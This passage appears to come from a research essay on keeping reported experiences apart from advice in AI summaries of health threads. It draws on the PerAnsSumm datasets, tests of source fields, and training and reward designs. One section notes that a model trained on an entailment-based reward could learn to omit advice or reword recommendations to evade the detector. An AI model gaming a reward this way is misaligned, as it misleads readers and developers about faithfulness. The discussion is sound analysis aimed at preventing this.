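Even careful annotators could produce much of an 8% rate by mistake. Let *f* be the share of advice-free summaries in which they wrongly find advice, and *h* the share of summaries with advice in which they find it. If the source labels are right, the true rate is

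(observed rate − *f*) / (*h* − *f*)

With *f* at 5% and *h* at 90%, an observed rate of 8% corresponds to a true rate of 3.5%. To estimate *f* and *h*, researchers could mix in summaries they wrote themselves, some with added advice and some without. The same check would work if a language model did the labeling.

### Sources that differ only in force

Real threads can show how often a model adds advice, but they are less useful for finding out why, because threads that contain advice tend to differ from those that don't in topic, length and tone. Researchers can control for this by writing pairs of sources that describe the same events and differ only in whether the writer is giving advice. For example, both versions might begin "I took magnesium for two weeks and slept better." One ends "I'd recommend it," and the other ends "I'm not telling anyone to do this." A harder pair would keep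 the comment the same and change the question it answers from "What should I try?" to "What happened to you?"

The summary should report a suggestion for one version of the text and only an experience for the other. The model should get credit for a pair only if it gets both right. Otherwise, a model that always wrote "One commenter suggests magnesium" would be right on half of the texts without distinguishing suggestions from experiences. Scoring by pairs would give that model zero, and would do the same for a model that always reported an experience. These two failures need different corrections, so the results should show which one occurred.

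Pairs like these could also test the scores. Researchers could compute each score for the summary "One commenter suggests magnesium" against both versions of the source. A score that distinguishes advising from reporting should be lower when the writer was only reporting. If it stays the same, it can't detect this kind of added advice, however well it matches human judgments about names and dates.

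## Methods that keep experience and advice apart

When Peters and Chin-Yee asked models to avoid inaccuracies, most overstated findings more often, so a general request for accuracy is unlikely to keep advice out of a summary. A more direct method is to summarize what people experienced separately from what they advised. Developers can also store each claim with its source, or train the model on examples that distinguish experience from advice.

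### Separate summaries for each kind of answer

Chaturvedi, Bhattacharya and Yadav (2024), in *Aspect-oriented Consumer Health Answer Summarization*, labeled 4,418 sentences from 210 health threads on the question site Yahoo! Answers. About a third were irrelevant, such as jokes and insults. Annotators marked the rest as suggestion, experience, information or question, and wrote a summary for each type that a thread contained.

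In *No perspective, no perception!! Perspective-aware Healthcare Answer Summarization*, Naik, Chandakacherla and colleagues (2024) did the same on a larger scale, with 3,167 threads from the same site and a fifth label for causes. Their annotators labeled passages within answers, because one answer often contains several kinds of information. In a thread about gallstones, for example, one person suggests a low-fat diet, explains why gallstones hurt and mentions having had the surgery, all in a single reply.

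This dataset, called PUMA, became the basis of a public competition, which Agarwal, Akhtar and Yadav (2025) describe in *Overview of the PerAnsSumm 2025 Shared Task on Perspective-aware Healthcare Answer Summarization*. The 23 teams had to find and label the passages, then summarize each type. One of the teams, Jang, Li and Cohan (2025), in *YaleNLP @ PerAnsSumm 2025*, counted 3,245 threads in the competition's version, 50 of them reserved for the final test. (That is slightly more than the published dataset and the 50 new threads add up to.)

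The teams' systems were good at recognizing which types an answer contained, and the best scored 92 out of 100. They were much worse at marking exactly where each passage began and ended, and the best score was 25. The rankings combine all five types, so they don't show how often a system mistook an experience for a suggestion.

Chaturvedi and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on their labels and tested it on 525 relevant sentences. It found 84% of the suggestions and 73% of the experiences. Calculating from the published percentages, we find that it labeled 264 sentences as suggestions and was wrong about 76 of them. At least 51 of those 76 were information, and at most 22 were experiences, since the model missed only 22 experiences in total.

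Suggestions were harder to tell from information than from experiences. This is understandable, because one of the researchers' examples of a suggestion is a statement that a doctor can give you a cortisone injection for shoulder pain, which could just as well be information if you read it without the question.

Lee, Pham and Uzuner (2025), in *MNLP at PerAnsSumm*, had a model check its labels a second time whenever the first label was uncertain, which happened for 21 of 1,039 passages. The second check changed one label from experience to suggestion because the writer was trying to persuade the reader, and that change may well have been right. But it also changed "Best of good luck from Italy" from information to a suggestion. Wishing someone luck is what Searle called an expressive, and it doesn't recommend anything. Lee and colleagues defend the change by citing a similar hopeful message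 in the training data that annotators had labeled a suggestion.

Their results also support the idea that the question helps a model recognize advice. GPT-4o scored 87 out of 100 at recognizing the types in an answer, but 81 when the researchers removed the question (apparently the one that started the thread).

Searching for typical phrases is a weaker method. Saeed (2025), in *Medifact at PerAnsSumm 2025*, combined phrase patterns with a small trained classifier, and this system scored 84 out of 100 at recognizing types. A version that relied more on patterns scored 73.

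### From labels to a summary

Qi, Zhu and Liang (2025), in *UMB@PerAnsSumm 2025*, describe a typical system from start to finish. Three small language models each estimate how likely a passage is to belong to each type, and a program averages their estimates. A larger model, Llama 3, then receives the passages of one type with a prompt that has it do the following:

1. Extract the key phrases from the passages.
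2. Begin the summary with fixed words for that type.
3. Use a set tone and keep to a definition of the type.
4. Write a short summary that includes the key phrases.

The opening words and tones come from Naik and colleagues, who used them with their model, PLASMA. The last column of the table gives PLASMA's ROUGE-1 score, which measures word overlap with human-written summaries.

| Type | Labeled passages | Opening words | Tone | ROUGE-1, out of 100 |
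|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 6,097 | "For information purposes" | Informative, educational | 27.7 |
| Suggestion | 5,176 | "It is suggested" | Advisory, recommending | 22.6 |
| Cause | 835 | "Some of the causes" | Explanatory, causal | 21.6 |
| Experience | 1,790 | "In user's experience" | Personal, narrative | 18.9 |
| Question | 411 | "It is inquired" | Seeking understanding | 10.9 |

Summaries of experiences scored lower than summaries of suggestions, perhaps because the training data contained about half as many of them. The scores look low partly because people word summaries differently. When two annotators' summaries of the same passages were compared with each other, the ROUGE-1 was only 36. The fixed openings account for some of a model's score, since most of the human-written summaries presumably start with the same words.

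Sorting the passages first seems to keep each summary on its subject. Chaturvedi and colleagues compared a model that received whole answers with one that received only sentences of the right type. Three of the researchers rated 21 summaries for relevance on a scale of 1 to 5, giving lower scores when, for example, an experience appeared among the suggestions. The average score was 3.1 without sorting and 4.4 with it. The researchers were rating their own system, but the difference is large.

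In the magnesium thread, a system like this should send C's "Ask a pharmacist first" to the suggestion summary and A's two weeks of magnesium to the experience summary. The suggestion summary would then not need to mention taking magnesium. But if the system mislabeled A's comment as a suggestion, the prompt would make the error worse, because the model would have to begin with "It is suggested" and use a "recommending" tone.

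A summary can also sound like the right type without being faithful. Naik and colleagues asked 50 people to identify the type of each summary and then rate its faithfulness from 1 to 5.

| Summaries by | Type identified correctly | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93% | 4.75 |
| GPT-4 | 94% | 3.66 |
| PLASMA | 87% | 3.98 |
| Flan-T5, the model PLASMA builds on | 71% | 3.81 |

GPT-4's summaries were the easiest to classify and the least faithful. The opening words probably helped readers classify them, since someone who reads "It is suggested" hardly needs the rest of the summary to choose "suggestion".

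### What a correct label leaves out

Chaturvedi and colleagues give the example of someone whose tongue hurts after chewing cinnamon gum. One reply says the gum is obviously too strong and tells the person to stop using it. The human-written summary of suggestions begins, "Don't use it anymore."

The label is correct, because the reply does give that advice. But the summary repeats the command without mentioning that it came from one commenter, so it reads as a direct instruction rather than a report of someone's advice. A reader who sees it under the heading "Suggestion" can't tell whether it came from one stranger, several strangers or the website.

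The experience summary in the same example combines sentences from two people but reads like one person's account. It opens with a first-person sentence about getting a sore tongue from sugar-free gum and mints, and continues, "I have the same reaction."

PUMA's instructions to annotators have the same gap. Annotators could open a suggestion summary with "It is suggested", "It is advised" or "Consider". The first two leave out who gave the advice, while "Consider" advises the reader directly. The instructions for experiences are better, since one recommended opening is "One user shared his experience".

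Even careful annotators can mix people up when they combine accounts. The experience summary for the gallstone thread says multiple people had surgery to remove kidney stones, but only one of the three people wrote about kidney stones. The other two were discussing gallbladder surgery. A model trained on this summary would learn to attribute one person's operation to the others.

Naik and colleagues left out a label for treatments because they didn't want their summaries to look like medical advice. They acknowledge that suggestions, causes and information can still convey medical advice indirectly. A better safeguard would be to attribute each statement to a speaker as well as labeling its type, as in "One commenter advised giving up the gum."

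### Storing the source in a labeled field

A model may record who said something, then drop the name when it shortens the text again. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, from August 2026, Kwon tested whether a note's format affects what survives this shortening. Kwon wrote 60 synthetic claims about subjects such as office projects, medicine and scheduling, and gave each a source and a level of certainty, which together make up its standing.

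Each claim appeared in two formats. One put the claim's source and certainty on separate labeled lines. For a claim about a patient's penicillin allergy, the "SOURCE" line named the patient's adult son, and the "CERTAINTY" line noted that nobody had checked his report against the records. In the other format, the same words followed the claim in brackets. A model then had to compress the note and seven unrelated ones to a total of either 25 or 12 words. Kwon ran each format three times at each limit, which gave 360 comparisons per model. A model that saw only the compressed text then judged whether the claim appeared as an established fact, appeared with its qualification or was missing.

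| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Standing kept with labeled fields | 30.3% | 56.1% |
| Standing kept with brackets | 14.4% | 40.8% |
| Claims that did better with fields | 37 | 30 |
| Claims that did better with brackets | 2 | 8 |

The remaining claims did equally well in both formats. Before running the test again on Haiku with 60 new claims, Kwon published a prediction and the rule for judging it. The difference was almost the same, with 28.6% keeping their standing in fields and 13.1% in brackets.

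Some of the claims in the first table had disappeared. At the 25-word limit, Haiku dropped 45% of the claims in fields and 52% of those in brackets. It turned 11% into plain facts with fields and 28% with brackets, which is a larger difference.

Fields differ from brackets in several ways, so Kwon also tested formats that changed one or two features at a time. Adding the labels "SOURCE" and "CERTAINTY" to otherwise identical lines raised retention by 9.7 percentage points on Haiku and 12.8 on Sonnet. Lengthening the bracketed note with the sentence "Filed with the rest" did not help on either model. It seemed to hurt on Sonnet, but a second scoring method, which used no language model, gave the opposite result, so Kwon concludes only that extra length doesn't help.

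Ordinary sentences such as "This came from the patient's adult son" may work as well as fields. Kwon detected no difference between the two on either model, though the results were too uncertain to show that they are equally effective. This is encouraging for summaries, since most people would rather read sentences than a form. But a simple program can check whether fields are filled in.

These results have several limitations. Both models come from the same company, and each judged its own compressed notes, though a second check with Haiku as the only judge agreed 98% of the time, and Kwon's own labels for 50 notes agreed 86% of the time. The effect was small when the model had more room. An earlier version with only ten claims, all about office work, found no clear effect, so the choice of claims can matter a great deal.

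Fields did worst when sources disagreed. In one example, the claim is that the Helsinki office owns a client relationship. The sales team said it did, but a planning document listed Berlin. The single "SOURCE" field has to hold both sources, so the disagreement again has to fit into one phrase. For claims like this, fields had almost no advantage on Sonnet. A format with room for several sources might fix this, but Kwon hasn't tested one.

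### A record for the magnesium thread

Recording the source and certainty of a comment doesn't show whether the commenter was reporting an experience or giving advice. We could add a field for force, which records that difference, and create a separate record for each report or piece of advice in the comment. "Content" is a better name than "claim" for what the commenter said, because advice isn't a claim.

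| Field | A | B | C, experience | C, advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONTENT | Slept better after two weeks of magnesium, having also stopped drinking coffee | Magnesium had no effect | Magnesium upset C's stomach | Ask a pharmacist before taking magnesium |
| SOURCE | A, own experience | B, own experience | C, own experience | C |
| CERTAINTY | Not hedged | Not hedged | Not hedged | Not hedged |
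| FORCE | Report; unclear whether also a suggestion | Report | Report | Advice |

Giving each commenter a separate record lets a summary report conflicting experiences without merging them. For example, if a commenter slept better after taking magnesium but had also stopped drinking coffee, the record keeps both details in the same field, so a model can't copy that field and omit the coffee detail. A summary based on three such records could read: "One commenter slept better after two weeks of magnesium, but had also stopped drinking coffee. Another noticed no effect. A third got an upset stomach and advised asking a pharmacist first."

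Nobody seems to have tested a field for force, and it could fail. A model that mistook A's story for advice would write "FORCE: Advice", and any program that used the record would then treat the mistake as fact. Kwon points out that a rumor marked "CERTAINTY: asserted" would likewise pass a check for missing fields. A fair test would have a model summarize many threads from records with and without the force field, then compare how much advice the summaries added and lost.

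### Training on example summaries

Developers can also train a model on pairs of threads and good summaries. For a thread *D* and a target summary *w*₁ … *w*ₙ, supervised training reduces the loss

−∑ log P(*w*ₜ | *w*₁ … *w*ₜ₋₁, *D*)

which makes the target's words more probable. The method teaches whatever the targets contain. If the target for the gum thread begins "Don't use it anymore", the model learns to issue other people's advice as its own.

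Naik and colleagues added a second loss to make PLASMA's summaries fit their type. For each type *i*, they calculate

*E*ᵢ = α₁*C*ᵢ + α₂*O*ᵢ + α₃*T*ᵢ

where *C*ᵢ is a classifier's probability that the summary belongs to that type, *O*ᵢ is how closely its first words match the fixed opening, and *T*ᵢ is how similar its meaning is to words describing the tone. The weights α are settings that the researchers choose. A formula turns these values into a probability for each type, and training raises the probability of the correct one.

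The second loss therefore rewards a suggestion summary for beginning "It is suggested" and sounding advisory. It never compares the summary with the thread, so "It is suggested to take magnesium" gets the same credit whether or not anybody suggested it. Only the ordinary loss on the target summaries could teach the model to distinguish the two cases. Removing the second loss had a small effect overall, lowering ROUGE-1 from 23.2 to 22.2.

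Two teams in the 2025 competition reported what supervised training did to their summaries. SummaC and AlignScore are automatic scores for factual consistency.

| | Score | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | ROUGE-L | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| | SummaC | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| | AlignScore | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Jang and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B | ROUGE-L | 0.22 | 0.19 |
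| | SummaC | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| | AlignScore | 0.31 | 0.25 |

Training made Qi and colleagues' summaries more like the human-written ones but no more consistent. Training lowered all three scores for Jang and colleagues, who say they had no time to try other settings. They got their best results by prompting GPT-4o without extra training, and adding three examples to the prompt did not help.

These results don't rule out supervised training, because neither team tried to teach the difference between reporting and advising. But they suggest that a few thousand examples with mixed standards are not enough. In a better training set, the target summaries would name the speaker and use verbs that show whether the speaker was reporting or advising.

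### Pairs that differ only in force

Supervised examples show a model what to write, but not which small change would have made the summary wrong. Preference training can show that change by pairing a better summary with a worse one. Both answers in a COPES pair usually gave advice, but for our purpose one summary should report the experience and the other should turn it into advice, with everything else kept the same.

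We can reuse the two versions of A's comment proposed for testing, which differ only in the last sentence, and give both the same two summaries:

| Last sentence of the comment | Preferred summary | Rejected summary |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm not telling anyone to do this." | "One commenter **describes** taking magnesium to sleep better, having also given up coffee." | "One commenter **recommends** taking magnesium to sleep better, having also given up coffee." |
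| "I'd recommend it." | The summary with "recommends" | The summary with "describes" |

The summaries are the same length, contain the same facts, and differ in one verb, so a model can't learn to prefer one because it is shorter or mentions coffee.

With only the first row, the model could learn never to write "recommends", and it would then lose advice that people really gave. The losses in direct preference optimization show why the second row prevents this. Let Δ be how strongly the model prefers "describes" to "recommends". The loss is ln(1 + e^−Δ) for the first row and ln(1 + e^Δ) for the second.

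If Δ is the same for both comments, the total loss is smallest when Δ is 0, where it is about 1.39. A fixed preference of 2 in favor of "describes" would raise the loss to 2.25. But if Δ is 2 for the first comment and −2 for the second, the loss falls to 0.25, which the model can reach only by using the last sentence of each comment.

A model trained on these pairs might still learn to look only for a few phrases such as "I'd recommend it". Some pairs should therefore change only the question, as in the proposed test. The preferred summary would use "describes" when the question was "What happened to you?" and "suggests" when it was "What should I try?" Other pairs should reject a summary that gives the advice without attributing it to a commenter, even when a commenter did recommend the remedy. No such training set seems to exist, so we don't know how well it would work or whether a model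 would apply what it learned to real threads.

### Why rewarding entailment may not be enough

Another approach is to let the model write summaries, have a program score them for faithfulness, and train the model to produce summaries that score higher. This avoids the need to write target summaries. Entailment is the obvious score, but training on it may not teach the model to handle advice correctly.

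If an entailment model gives "Take magnesium to sleep better" a high score because the thread is also about magnesium and sleep, training on that score will make such instructions more common. A developer who used the score only to measure faithfulness could ignore an occasional mistake like this, but a model in training writes many summaries and learns from whichever ones score well.

Entailment scores also don't penalize omissions. Suppose a summary has two sentences about experiences that score 0.95 each and one reporting C's advice that scores 0.85. The average is 0.92. Leaving out the advice raises the average to 0.95, so training would favor a summary that no longer mentions the pharmacist.

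A developer could count added and lost recommendations separately:

reward = entailment score − *a* × (recommendations added) − *b* × (recommendations lost)

With *b* at 0.5, leaving out C's advice would lower the reward from 0.92 to 0.45. The weights *a* and *b* don't have to be equal, and a developer might penalize a lost warning more than a lost tip about tea.

This reward would work only as well as the program that finds the recommendations. If the program recognized "Take magnesium" but missed "Magnesium is worth a try", the model could learn to write the second sentence instead. People would need to keep reading samples of the summaries during training and correct the program when it missed recommendations like this.

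### What developers' published rules ask for

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a set of rules for how its models should behave, has models treat instructions inside quoted text or attached files as information by default, not as orders. The rule is there to stop a web page from taking control of a model. The same distinction would be useful in summaries, where "Ask a pharmacist first" is C's advice, not the model's. But the rule covers only whether the model follows such instructions, so a model could obey it and still repeat C's advice without attribution.

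The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2026 applies its honesty rules to sincere assertions and allows Claude to explain a view in context without endorsing it. Claude can therefore report advice without giving it. The constitution also encourages Claude to volunteer information that a user would want, but warns against needless caveats and moralizing. These last two principles are so general that they could be used to justify either adding a safety tip to a summary or leaving it out.

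A model can follow both companies' rules by finishing the summary before adding anything else. If nobody in the thread had mentioned a pharmacist, the model could still write, "The commenters don't mention this, but magnesium can interact with some medicines." The reader gets the warning and knows it isn't from the thread.

### What these methods cost

Faithful summaries take more space. "Take magnesium to sleep better" is five words, while the three-sentence summary based on the records is about 30. Most readers can spare the extra seconds, but a phone notification may not have room for that many words. There, "Three people discuss magnesium for sleep, with mixed results" is better than the instruction because it leaves out details without adding advice.

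Experience and advice are harder to keep apart in summaries of long threads, because attributing each account separately would make the summary too long. A summary can group similar accounts, as in "Twelve people slept better, nine noticed no change and four advised seeing a doctor." This requires the model to count correctly, and it loses details such as A's coffee, so one or two accounts may need to stay separate.

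A model that overcorrects to avoid giving advice may also make a summary less faithful, by adding doubts that nobody expressed or weakening advice that someone gave. "One commenter felt that magnesium might possibly have helped them sleep" makes A sound unsure, when A wrote plainly about sleeping better. The coffee already gives the reader a reason to be cautious. Reducing C's advice to "One commenter mentioned pharmacists" would be worse, because a reader could miss a useful warning.

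If someone gives a chatbot the thread and asks, "Should I try magnesium?", a neutral report doesn't answer the question. The model can report the thread and then give its own advice: "One of three commenters slept better on magnesium, but had also given up coffee. One noticed no effect, and one got an upset stomach and advised asking a pharmacist first. If you drink coffee, I'd suggest cutting down on that before buying anything." No commenter recommended cutting down on coffee, but including this advice doesn't make the summary faulty, because the reader asked for a recommendation and can see that it comes from the chatbot.
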